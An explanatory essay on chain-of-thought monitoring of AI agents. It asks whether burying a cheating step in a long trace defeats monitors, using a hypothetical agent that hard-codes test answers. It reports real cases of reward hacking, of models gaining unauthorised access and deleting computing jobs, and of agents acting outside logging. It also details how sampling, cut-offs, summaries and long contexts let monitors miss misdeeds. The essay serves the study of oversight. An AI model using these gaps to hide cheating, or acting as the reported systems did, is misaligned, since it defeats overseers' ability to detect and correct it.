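# Hiding a decisive step in a long chain of thought: can verbose reasoning defeat monitors?

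## What would it mean to bury a step in a chain of thought?

Chain-of-thought monitoring oversees AI systems by reading their written reasoning. Many current systems write out their reasoning, sometimes at great length, before they answer a question or take an action. A second AI model can check that text for signs of cheating, sabotage or other misbehaviour. This works only if the revealing passage is in the text and the reader notices it. Length makes it harder to notice, because one incriminating sentence is easy to miss among twenty thousand innocent words, especially if a plausible excuse comes with it.

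### Models, traces and monitors

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of text that is often a word or a piece of one. Each new token is added to the input used to compute the next. A chain of thought, or trace, is the text such a model writes on the way to an answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning system as one that generates these intermediate steps before it gives a final output. A user can get a trace from an ordinary model with the right prompt. Developers of reasoning models train them to produce traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

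In the simplest form of that training, the reward depends only on the final result, not on the reasoning. In the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations see this as an opportunity. A model may learn to keep an intention to cheat out of its answers but still write it in its reasoning, where training has not penalised it.

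The same training can also teach reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. To catch such behaviour, developers use monitors, which are models that read a trace, or the full transcript of a session with its tool calls and their results, and flag suspected misbehaviour. The system can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or refer the case to a person. According to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

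### Step 137

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent, a reasoning model that can open and edit files and run programs, to repair its pricing software. The agent has to make three failing tests pass, each of which checks whether the software calculates the correct delivery charge for an order. It works for 200 steps, most of them a short passage of reasoning followed by an action, such as opening a file, trying a fix, running the tests or reading the error. At 150 tokens a step, the trace is 30,000 tokens long, or over 20,000 words.

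At step 137, the agent still hasn't found the fault and decides to special-case the test inputs. It adds a few lines that recognise the three test orders and return the expected charges. The tests pass, but real customers continue to be charged the wrong amount. Step 137 is the decisive step because it is where the agent chooses to cheat. A monitor must notice this step, which makes up half of one per cent of the trace.

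The agent could bury this step, rationalize it or omit it.

A buried step is stated plainly in the chain of thought but surrounded by a lot of innocuous text. For example, the agent writes that it cannot find the fault and will hard-code the three values, then continues for another 63 steps about rounding and file formats. Anyone who takes in that sentence knows what happened. Burying works if the monitor never reaches the sentence, perhaps because it reads only part of the trace to save time and money, or if it reads the sentence but gives it no weight among the rest of the text.

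Rationalization also leaves the step in the text, together with reasons that make it look acceptable. Suppose the agent writes that the three orders fall under old contracts with fixed charges, so a lookup table is the cleanest repair, but no such contracts exist. A monitor that accepts stated reasons without checking them can miss the problem however carefully it reads. Looking up the contracts would reveal it.

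When a step is omitted, the chain of thought never mentions it. Step 136 is about rounding, step 138 is about documentation, and nothing between them mentions the special cases that appear in the code. Even a careful reader of the trace can't find the omitted step, so someone has to inspect the edit itself.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, divide the cases differently, into post-hoc rationalization, encoded reasoning and internalized reasoning. Their post-hoc rationalization is narrower than the contract excuse because it covers only a model that already has its answer and works backwards to an explanation. An agent could also talk itself into the lookup table as it reasons. Encoded reasoning hides information in text that seems readable, while internalized reasoning doesn't appear in the text. Both would look like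 omission to a monitor that takes words at their ordinary meaning.

Burying a step also evades some existing measures of trace quality. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning that the output required). Omitting a step lowers coverage, but burying it lowers neither measure, since every sentence is readable and nothing is missing.

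Some trained models omit the decisive step from their reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on flawed rewards cheated on at least 59% of coding tasks, against at most 15% for control models. Their traces either appeared compliant or collapsed into short, uninformative phrases. In the exceptions, two of OpenAI's open-weight models stayed verbose and drafted their solution in the trace. The extra text helped the monitor, which could check the draft and correctly flagged the cheating.

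### Why the step might be in the text at all

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect reasoning traces to be informative. Models can't do some tasks without writing their reasoning down (necessity), and they tend to write it down even when they don't need to (propensity).

The case for necessity rests on how transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models, process text. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers. While it computes a token, information can move up the stack and from earlier tokens to later ones, but not back down. A result from a high layer can return to the bottom, where further work could build on it, only if the model writes a token and reads it in again. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the written text at some point, much as a person doing long division needs paper. Korbak and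 colleagues describe this use of text as working memory.

That alone would not make the text readable, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. According to the paper, current models probably do not do this much, because they learned from human writing to use words roughly as people do.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on the argument. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through something readable, and they count it in elementary operations such as one addition or one multiplication. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family they calculate an upper bound of

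11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations, and at the model's maximum length the bound is 11,662. Writing a trace of 30,000 tokens lets the model string 30,000 such computations together. In a recurrent network, which hands its internal state on from token to token, the depth grows in proportion to T instead, so the network could reason its way through a whole document without a readable word.

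How long models will need to write out their reasoning depends partly on how they are designed. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that a closely related measure has grown slowly across open-weight models in recent years. The worry became concrete in September 2026 with reports that OpenAI's Astra model runs part of its network in a loop, which lets it compute more before it has to write. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

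Propensity, a model's habit of writing out reasoning when it doesn't need to, is the weaker support for monitoring, though it accounts for some of the most striking cases of monitors catching misbehavior. Misbehaving models have written "Let's hack" in their traces without needing to. Korbak and colleagues say nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far comes from this habit and how much from necessity. The difference matters because a habit can change, for instance if a model becomes aware that a monitor reads its trace, or if a training penalty on long traces teaches it to skip steps.

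*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. The study tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what a chain of thought contains. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning can increase models' control over its contents. The paper describes both measures as imperfect proxies.

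Even when a model needs a chain of thought to complete a task, only some of its reasoning has to appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that the trace for a hard task may contain only the benign-looking part, while the incriminating part happens inside the network.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found a harmless version of this in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave open-weight models a difficult medical diagnosis task and compared their answers with and without particular facts about the patient. If a model reaches the right diagnosis in 50 runs out of 100 when it knows the patient's sex, for example, and in 40 when it doesn't, then sex must have mattered in at least 10 of the 50, or 20%. The researchers counted a trace as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that answer without one. Among correct answers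 with a necessary trace, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

No model in that experiment had anything to hide, so the result is little evidence about deceit. It does establish that a model can need its trace to reach the answer without needing it for the one step a monitor is looking for. The same may well be true of the pricing agent. Finding the fault takes pages of working, but the idea of hard-coding three values takes hardly any, and the agent could act on it with no written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become dependable when the suspect reasoning itself requires many consecutive tokens. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether the most serious harms require reasoning of that kind.

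### What burying requires

A model that can leave step 137 out has little need to bury it. Burying is the option for a model that has to write the step down, or cannot break the habit, and would still like it to go unnoticed. For that to succeed, four things must hold together:

- The model has a reason to hide. If it expects no reader, or no consequences, it may as well write the step plainly and briefly.
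- It can write such a trace. It must shape its own text while still getting the work done, and whether models can do this at length is a matter for experiment.
- The monitor misses the step, either because it never reads the passage or because it reads the passage and lets it go.
- The actions alone do not give it away. In the pricing example they might: three order numbers now sit in the code, where any competent reviewer who opens the file will see them. In a change that touches forty files, perhaps nobody opens that one.

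Suppose, for illustration, that agents cheat in 1,000 sessions. In 500 of them the agent has a reason to hide, in 100 of those it manages to write the trace it needs, the monitor misses 30 of the 100, and the actions look innocent in 15 of the 30. Burying has then succeeded in 1.5% of the cheating sessions. But the four conditions are probably not independent. A more capable model might be better both at shaping its trace and at making its actions look ordinary, which would raise the success rate quickly.

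Intent matters less than the list suggests, because a long-winded agent can bury a step by accident. This only requires that the monitor miss the step and that the agent's actions look innocent. Overseers also can't simply rely on the actions instead. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, which means that actions often don't reveal the problem.

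### Catch rates and false alarms

We can measure a monitor by its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Suppose it reads 1,000 sessions, 20 of which contain cheating. If it flags 16 of those 20, its catch rate is 80%. If it also flags 49 of the 980 innocent sessions, its false-alarm rate is 5%. Reviewers then have 65 sessions to check, and only about a quarter of them contain cheating, because cheating is so rare in this example that even a low false-alarm rate produces most of the flags.

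Neither number means much alone, because a monitor that flagged every session would have a catch rate of 100% and be useless. Some studies therefore multiply the catch rate by the share of innocent cases that the monitor doesn't flag, and call the product g-mean². Here it is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The best score for any model in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* was 0.34.

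*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) shows how a monitor's catch rate can be misleading on its own. Monitors had to detect whether a nudge in the prompt had changed a model's behaviour. In one setting, explicitly telling the model to act on the nudge raised the catch rate by 11 percentage points, but the combined score rose only from 0.486 to 0.496 because extra false alarms offset most of the gain. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful where having the model try again takes few resources.

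In these terms, the claim that a long trace can hide a step means that, at a constant false-alarm rate, the catch rate falls as more innocent text surrounds the same decisive step. Burying a step adds words without adding evidence, so a fair test has to keep step 137 as it is and vary only the other 199. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor, but length there increased with the amount of computation the models spent on reasoning, and a model that reasons for longer probably writes down more of the relevant evidence.

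## What does a monitor lose by reading only part of a trace?

A monitor that reads the pricing agent's whole trace once, at the end, processes 30,000 tokens but reports too late to stop anything. To catch step 137 before the change reaches customers, the shop has to call the monitor while the agent is still working. If the monitor rereads the trace from the beginning after every step, its 200 calls process about 3 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the trace. The total grows with the square of the trace's length, so a session of 2,000 steps requires 300 million tokens, a thousand times the length of that session's trace.

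Caching, or storing intermediate results for reuse, avoids much of that repetition, but monitoring still takes a lot of computation. *The Agent Knew* (2026), which compares text monitors with less computationally demanding checks on an agent's internal activity, found that even in the best case the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as the agent's own turn. For mixture-of-experts agents, which run only part of their network for each token, the figure was 41 to 64 times. A single call took about 33 seconds, so an agent that waited for a verdict after each of 200 steps would wait about an hour and fifty minutes in total.

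So overseers economise. They use smaller models as monitors, check only a sample of steps, cut the input short or work from summaries.

### What developers have documented

The most detailed public accounts come from Anthropic. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a monitor for the company's internal use of its coding agent. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor runs on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raises about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model discards common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condenses the remaining transcripts. A researcher reviews the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week.

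Calling a monitor on 10% of actions is different from reading 10% of the trace. Each of these calls covers the whole session up to that point, so step 137 comes before the monitor if any of steps 137 to 200 triggers a call. If calls fall independently at random, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9⁶⁴, or 99.9%. The main loss is time, about nine steps on average. Acts near the end of a session are much more exposed to luck: a cheat at step 198 has a 27% chance of coming before the monitor, and one at step 200 has a 10% chance. (More frequent calls do catch more in experiments.)

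A delay of nine steps can be long enough for an agent to complete a harmful act. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) labelled the stretch of a transcript between an agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harm. The median stretch was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and 2 when malicious text in a tool's output had hijacked the agent. If each message had an independent 10% chance of triggering a call to the monitor, at least one call would fall within a 10-message stretch 65% of the time, but within a 2-message stretch only 19% of the time.

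Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes two monitors. An output-only monitor reads what the agent has just written. A fuller monitor also reads the prompt, which normally contains the earlier steps, and it receives everything the output-only monitor flags. The sampling rates depend on where the traffic comes from. The security blog ai.rud.is lists the August rates in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last column below applies them to the pricing agent, assuming that every step is one eligible call, sampling is independent and the prompt contains all earlier steps.

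| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share of calls | Chance that it reads step 137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from common agent software | Output only | All | 100% |
| Other reasoning with signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 12% |
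| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% | 1.3% |

The same cheat would almost certainly reach the fuller monitor if the agent ran in a common coding tool, but probably never would if the agent ran from a home-made script. About half of the tokens from agent software reach the fuller monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. Some activity reaches no monitor. The blog describes how an agent outside the logging system started other agents, one of which deleted many computing jobs, and Anthropic found out from the deletion.

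Anthropic's monitoring covered tests of its models less thoroughly than everyday work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. Its models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during such tests. The earliest was in April, but Anthropic did not begin the transcript review that found them until 23 July. It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents and added a classifier that can block an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs.

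Sampling rates for each kind of traffic don't reveal the overall share sampled unless the volumes are public too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that independent evaluators work inside the companies and check, among other things, whether monitors adequately cover the agent activity that matters. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared confidential information about their monitoring for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each could redact what it had supplied, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. If a company publishes no details about its monitor, an outsider can't tell whether it reads whole transcripts, samples or only the most recent part.

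### Twenty steps out of two hundred

Now take a cheaper monitor that reads 20 of the 200 steps, chosen at random, and nothing else. If only step 137 mentions the special cases, the chance that the sample includes it is 20/200, or 10%. If three steps mention them, the chance of drawing at least one is

1 − (180 × 179 × 178) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 27%.

The fraction is the probability that all three mentions fall among the 180 unread steps.

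If the session grows to 2,000 steps and the monitor still reads 20, it sees a single mention 1% of the time and at least one of three mentions about 3% of the time. The rates fall even though the mentions are no better hidden. To get back to 10% for a single mention, the monitor must read 200 steps, so the number of steps it reads has to grow in proportion to the trace.

These figures are upper limits, because a monitor can read the decisive step and fail to recognise the cheat. If it recognises the cheat 80% of the time, the 10% becomes 8%, and the 27% becomes about 22%. Even so, a much weaker monitor can be worth using if it is cheap enough to read the whole trace. Suppose a good monitor recognises the step 95% of the time, and one that costs a tenth as much recognises it 60% of the time. For the same money, the good monitor reads 20 of 200 steps and catches 9.5% of such cheats, while the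 cheap one reads all 200 and catches 60%. Overseers would still have to compare the two monitors' false alarms.

Whether a monitor recognises a decisive step also depends on the surrounding text. "I'll return the fixed charge for these three orders" is damning if the reader knows that the task was to repair the calculation, but on its own it could describe a legitimate pricing rule. A monitor that reads steps in isolation will therefore probably recognise fewer decisive ones than it would in context.

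One remedy is to read a continuous stretch, but this lowers the chance of finding a mention when the mentions are close together. If a monitor divides the trace into ten blocks of 20 steps and reads one at random, three mentions in three different blocks give it a 30% chance of finding one. If the mentions are at steps 137, 138 and 139, they are all in the same block and the chance is 10%, the same as for a single mention. Such clustering may be common, because agents tend to discuss a matter while they are working on it.

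Random sampling does worse when a cheat has no single decisive step. The agent might copy the three test orders into a settings file at step 40, write a general lookup function at step 95 and connect the two at step 160, and none of these steps would look alarming alone. A monitor would need to see all three, and a random sample of 20 steps contains all three about 0.09% of the time. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent spread a covert task over several proposed code changes. Monitors that just saw more history missed it, and only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it.

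In Anthropic's tests on three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company's work, the output-only monitor almost always flagged several outputs in a conversation. The single-mention figure is therefore too pessimistic for behaviour like that. But those models weren't explicitly trained to conceal their sabotage, so the result doesn't settle how often the monitor would flag a model that was careful to hide it.

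Sampling is more likely to catch reward hacking that an agent repeats over many sessions. If an agent cheats in 20 sessions and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of discovering it each time, the probability of catching the agent at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Anthropic relies on a similar argument for deliberate attacks. If a model attacks with the same independent probability at each good opportunity, the chance that it attacks exactly once is at most 44% with three opportunities, and this maximum falls towards 37% as the number of opportunities grows. So the model will probably either never attack or attack at least twice. But at the attack rate that makes a single attack most likely, never attacking accounts for more than half of that combined probability. With many opportunities at that rate, 58% of the models that attack at all do so only once, and the share is higher for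 models that attack more rarely. An overseer who relies on repetition is therefore much less likely to catch a rare act than a common one.

### Reading only the beginning or the end

A fixed cut-off is simpler than a random sample. The monitor reads only the first 20 steps, or the last 20. Some cut-off is unavoidable when a transcript is longer than the monitor's context window, and coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens.

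If decisive steps were equally likely to fall anywhere in a 200-step trace, reading the last 20 steps would catch 10% of them, the same as reading 20 steps at random. But a monitor that reads only the last 20 steps will always read a cheat at step 190 and never read one at step 137. If the agent consistently takes its shortcuts in the middle of the trace, after its early attempts have failed and before it tidies up, the monitor will miss them in every session, no matter how many sessions it checks.

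An agent can also learn to exploit the cut-off without reasoning about it or intending to. Suppose developers penalise an agent during training whenever the monitor flags it, and the monitor reads only the end of each trace. Only cheats that come late in the trace lose reward, so training favours early cheating. If the monitor samples the trace at random instead, every position carries the same risk, so training favours no position. It could still teach the agent to mention the cheat less often.

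Coverage that varies by type of traffic resembles a cut-off in that a model could learn where the gaps are. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI with enough situational awareness could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring altogether. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to guess the most important weaknesses, the model did not name them. Anthropic therefore treats the gaps as roughly a fixed reduction in the catch rate, as they would be under random sampling. That seems reasonable for a model that doesn't know where the gaps are. A model that found out could cheat there, and the loss would no longer be a fixed percentage.

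### Summaries and filters

A summariser reads every step but keeps only some. Condensing the pricing agent's trace to 300 words leaves an average of one and a half words per step, so anyone who reads only the summary will see step 137 only if the summariser picks it out as important.

Losses compound across the stages of a monitoring pipeline. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of cheating sessions, a filter keeps 80% of those flags, the summary includes the decisive step in 90% of what remains, and the human reviewer recognises it 90% of the time. The whole pipeline then catches only 58% of cheating sessions, even though each stage keeps at least 80% of those that reach it.

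Anthropic has published a little evidence on the middle of such a pipeline, where a filtering stage discards 95% of the fuller monitor's flags. When staff slipped five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, four reached the researchers, though five cases are too few to estimate a rate. In two incidents in real use, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor read the decisive step in both, recognised it and flagged it, but neither incident reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the later stage concentrated on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

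Quoting loses less than paraphrasing. Pramod and colleagues test one setup in which an extractor model copies out passages word for word and an evaluator model scores them. If the extractor picks step 137, the evaluator sees it as the agent wrote it. Pramod and colleagues also cite a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when shown less. This finding favours selecting passages by relevance, which requires a model to read the whole text first, but not discarding nine-tenths of the text unread.

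### One score for the whole trace

A monitor that reads a trace in pieces produces many scores, and the overseer has to turn them into one decision. Suppose it gives step 137 a suspicion score of 0.9 and each of the other 199 steps a score of 0.1. The average is

(0.9 + 199 × 0.1) / 200 = 0.104.

In a trace of 2,000 steps, the average score would be 0.1004. An innocent session on a slightly sensitive subject, with every step scored at 0.12, would look more suspicious than the trace with the cheating step. Averaging hides that step even though the monitor has read it and scored it correctly.

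The maximum stays at 0.9 however long the trace is. Pramod and colleagues in effect use this rule, since they flag a trace as soon as the score at any point reaches a threshold. But the rule produces more false alarms as traces get longer. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of innocent chunks, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 18% of innocent traces with 20 chunks (1 − 0.99²⁰) and 87% of those with 200. Pramod and colleagues limit this by choosing a threshold at which fewer than 10% of innocent traces are flagged.

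A stricter threshold also misses more cheats, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of how many. In this model, the scores of innocent chunks follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score of the decisive chunk follows the same distribution shifted up by 3. The threshold is set so that 5% of innocent traces raise an alarm, whatever their length.

| Chunks in the trace | False-alarm rate allowed per chunk (maximum rule) | Catch rate with the maximum | Catch rate with the average |
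|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 60% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.026% | 35% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.0026% | 19% | 6% |

Flagging traces at random would catch 5%, so by 2,000 chunks the average is barely better than chance. The maximum does much better but still loses most of its power. This hypothetical monitor scores every chunk equally well, and the evidence in the decisive chunk never changes. Its catch rate falls because a longer trace gives harmless chunks more chances to score highly by luck, so the threshold has to rise. Different bell curves or a gap other than 3 would change the exact percentages, but the catch rate would still fall as traces get longer.

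The assumption of independence matters more. Chunks of one trace share a subject, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same traces. Suppose one innocent trace in ten deals with computer security, and a monitor wrongly flags 10% of the chunks in those traces and none in the others. Its overall false-alarm rate is still 1% per chunk. But with 200 chunks to a trace, it wrongly flags about 10% of innocent traces, instead of the 87% it would flag if false alarms were independent. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere between these cases, so developers can't predict the false-alarm rate per trace from the rate per chunk and have to measure it on whole traces of realistic length.

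Misses can also be correlated. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of three mentions of a cheat, reading all three gives it a 99% chance of catching the cheat. If the agent uses the same harmless-sounding phrase each time, and the monitor either always recognises that phrase or never does, the chance stays at 80%. Pramod and colleagues run the monitor several times on the same passage and average the results, which smooths out random variation in its scores but doesn't help it catch a phrase it consistently misses.

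One compromise between the average and the maximum is to require two flagged chunks before raising an alarm. If a trace has 20 chunks and each innocent chunk has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, this rule reduces false alarms from 18% of innocent traces to 1.7%. But it also misses nearly every cheat that appears in only one chunk, as a buried step does.

### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

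Reading a few random places in a long text can be enough to check it if the author has to write it in a suitable form. A probabilistically checkable proof is a mathematical proof written in such a form. The checker reads only the symbols at a few random positions, then accepts or rejects. If the statement is true, a properly written proof always passes. If it is false, any purported proof fails at least half of the time, so ten independent checks let a false claim through less than once in a thousand attempts. In 1992, Arora, Safra, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy proved that every statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check efficiently also has a proof of this kind, and that the number of symbols the checker reads stays fixed however long the proof is.

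Spreading every error over much of the text lets a monitor catch it by reading only a small part. In a toy example, each of 200 steps gets one bit, which is 0 if the step is honest and 1 if it cheats. The encoded text records, for every possible group of steps, whether the number of cheating steps in that group is even or odd. If no step cheats, every entry is even. If only step 137 cheats, the entry is odd for every group that includes step 137, which is half of all groups. Any other pattern of cheating also makes exactly half of the entries odd. Ten random entries therefore expose the cheating with probability 1 − 1/2¹⁰, or 99.9%, whereas ten steps picked at random from a plain list of the bits would include a single cheating step 5% of the time.

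A dishonest author could write "even" everywhere, so the checker also needs tests that check the entries against one another and against the statement being proved. For instance, the entries for two groups determine the entry for the steps that belong to exactly one of them, so the checker can read all three and compare. The full list would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, far too many to write down, so usable constructions rely on more compact codes.

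An ordinary trace has no such redundancy. If the agent deletes its sentence at step 137, the other 199 steps may read exactly as before, because steps about rounding or file formats don't have to change when a cheat occurs elsewhere. A program could add redundancy by encoding the finished text, but this would only help detect later tampering with the text. Encoding whether each step cheats would require judging all 200 steps first, which is the reading that sampling was supposed to avoid.

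A proof also needs an exact statement to prove. "The three tests pass" is exact, but it is true of the cheating agent, so a valid probabilistically checkable proof of it would pass every check. The shop's owners want to know whether the agent repaired the calculation as they intended, and nobody has a formal definition of that to use in a proof.

Ordinary prose has some repetition. The agent may mention the lookup table again when it writes the documentation or reports its work, and only measurement can show how concentrated the decisive content of real traces is. But this repetition is optional, whereas a probabilistically checkable proof requires it. An agent can mention the table once instead of three times without making its code any worse, and this cuts the sampler's chance of finding a mention from 27% to 10%.

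## Do monitors that read the whole record miss more when it is long?

A monitor that reads the whole transcript can still miss the decisive step. When experimenters keep a misdeed fixed and add innocent material around it, monitors miss it more often, sometimes many times more often. The size of the increase varies with the model, the position of the misdeed and the kind of material around it.

### 800,000 tokens of ordinary work

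In May 2026, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a test of monitors on transcripts as long as real coding sessions. Earlier test collections rarely contained transcripts longer than 100,000 tokens, so the researchers built longer ones in two ways. In the needle test, they took a harmless session from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and attached a plainly malicious command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside server, to one of the agent's own commands. In the padding test, they started with transcripts from MonitorBench, an existing collection, in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They added harmless coding sessions either before the misdeed or both before and after it.

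The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all frontier models at the time. Each read the full transcript and answered true or false to whether it contained harmful actions, using a prompt similar to one Anthropic uses for automated review. The researchers adjusted the prompt's wording for each model until that model wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts.

The monitors missed the firewall cases 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded them as they did in the original transcripts. That much padding equals more than 5,000 steps at the pricing agent's rate of 150 tokens a step. The obvious commands in the needle test also became much harder to find, and none of the three monitors caught all of them at the longer length.

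The practical effect of such a factor depends on how often the monitor misses short cases. A monitor that misses 2% of them would miss 4% after a twofold increase and 60% after a thirtyfold one. Because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, a thirtyfold increase is possible only for a monitor that missed at most about 3% of short cases. So the monitor with the largest relative increase in misses looked excellent on short transcripts. Short tests can mislead in other settings too. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports that two of seven monitors were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop.

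The researchers did not measure the false-alarm rate precisely, so the extra misses may have a milder explanation. A monitor might apply a higher threshold for flagging long transcripts without becoming any worse at telling malicious from innocent ones. Suppose, as in the earlier bell-curve model, that malicious cases score 3 standard deviations above innocent ones on average. A monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate then misses 17% of the malicious cases, and one with a 0.1% rate misses 54%. A higher threshold alone could therefore triple the misses, and an overseer might undo that by rewording the prompt. But it is a poor explanation for a thirtyfold increase. In a model of the same kind, going from 2% missed to 60% missed would require false alarms to fall from 2% to less than one in 100,000.

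Whatever the causes, a monitor that misses more in long records is more likely to miss misbehavior that comes late. The researchers point out that a misaligned agent that could not normally get past the monitor might succeed by waiting until the session is long. The pricing agent could also benefit by accident, if it gives up on an honest repair only after thousands of failed steps.

### The middle of a transcript

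When all the padding comes first, the misdeed is the last thing the monitor reads. When the researchers instead put 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended thinking (a chain of thought of its own) caught only 5% of the cases. With extended thinking, Opus 4.6's catch rate also fell, but by much less. In the needle test, monitors likewise had the most trouble when the planted command was in the middle, especially without extended thinking.

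Other tasks show different position effects. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small open-weight models numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. As the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens in the main experiments, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences. They generally did best on those at the beginning, although in longer lists they sometimes did about as well on those in the middle. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report on 18 models, tested whether models could answer a question from one sentence planted in a long text. Chroma tried 11 positions for the sentence and found no notable difference between them. But when Chroma asked models to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it, they placed the odd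 word correctly most often when it came early.

The weak spot in the middle therefore needs to be measured for each monitor and task. It would be a problem for monitors of coding agents, because agents often gather information before they make the choices that matter. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the error responsible for the outcome in 486 failed agent runs. The error was often in the middle or later part of the run, as step 137 of 200 would be.

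Ghorbanpour and Fraser also noticed that when their models judged sentences one at a time, they flagged far too many as harmful, and so missed few. When the same sentences came in a list, the number of flags moved closer to the true number of harmful sentences, but the models still often picked the wrong ones. They suggest that models can use a list to estimate roughly how many harmful sentences to expect, but not to identify which they are. If monitors behave in the same way, they would easily miss an isolated decisive step in a clean transcript, because everything around it suggests that there is nothing to find. That is a conjecture, since harmful sentences made up at least 5% of most of these inputs, a share at least ten times that of step 137.

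### Suspicion of innocent sessions

Length can also make a monitor suspicious of innocent work. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested seven Claude models, the newest from the 4.5 generation, on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's email, works out how much she owes her friends and pays them. The original transcripts are 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers added email and file searches to make versions longer than 50,000 tokens.

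They then planted one of four faults at the beginning, middle or end:

- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the correct one.
- The user asks it to pay whoever holds a certain role, and it pays somebody else.
- It splits a large prohibited transfer into several small ones.
- It takes money from a budget that the user had ruled out.

Each malicious transcript had a matching innocent one without the fault. The monitor saw the agent's tool calls and their results, but not its reasoning, and gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues define the suspicion gap as the average malicious score minus the average innocent score. If malicious transcripts average 4.0 and innocent ones 1.8, the gap is 2.2. If both average 3.1, the gap is zero, and the scores don't distinguish malicious transcripts from innocent ones on average.

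For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between scores for malicious and innocent transcripts was reasonable on shorter transcripts and close to zero beyond 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors could even score innocent transcripts higher than malicious ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overload, in which a model that can't keep track of who should receive what falls back on general suspicion. Their scores are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because they show only the model's verdict, not how the model reached it.

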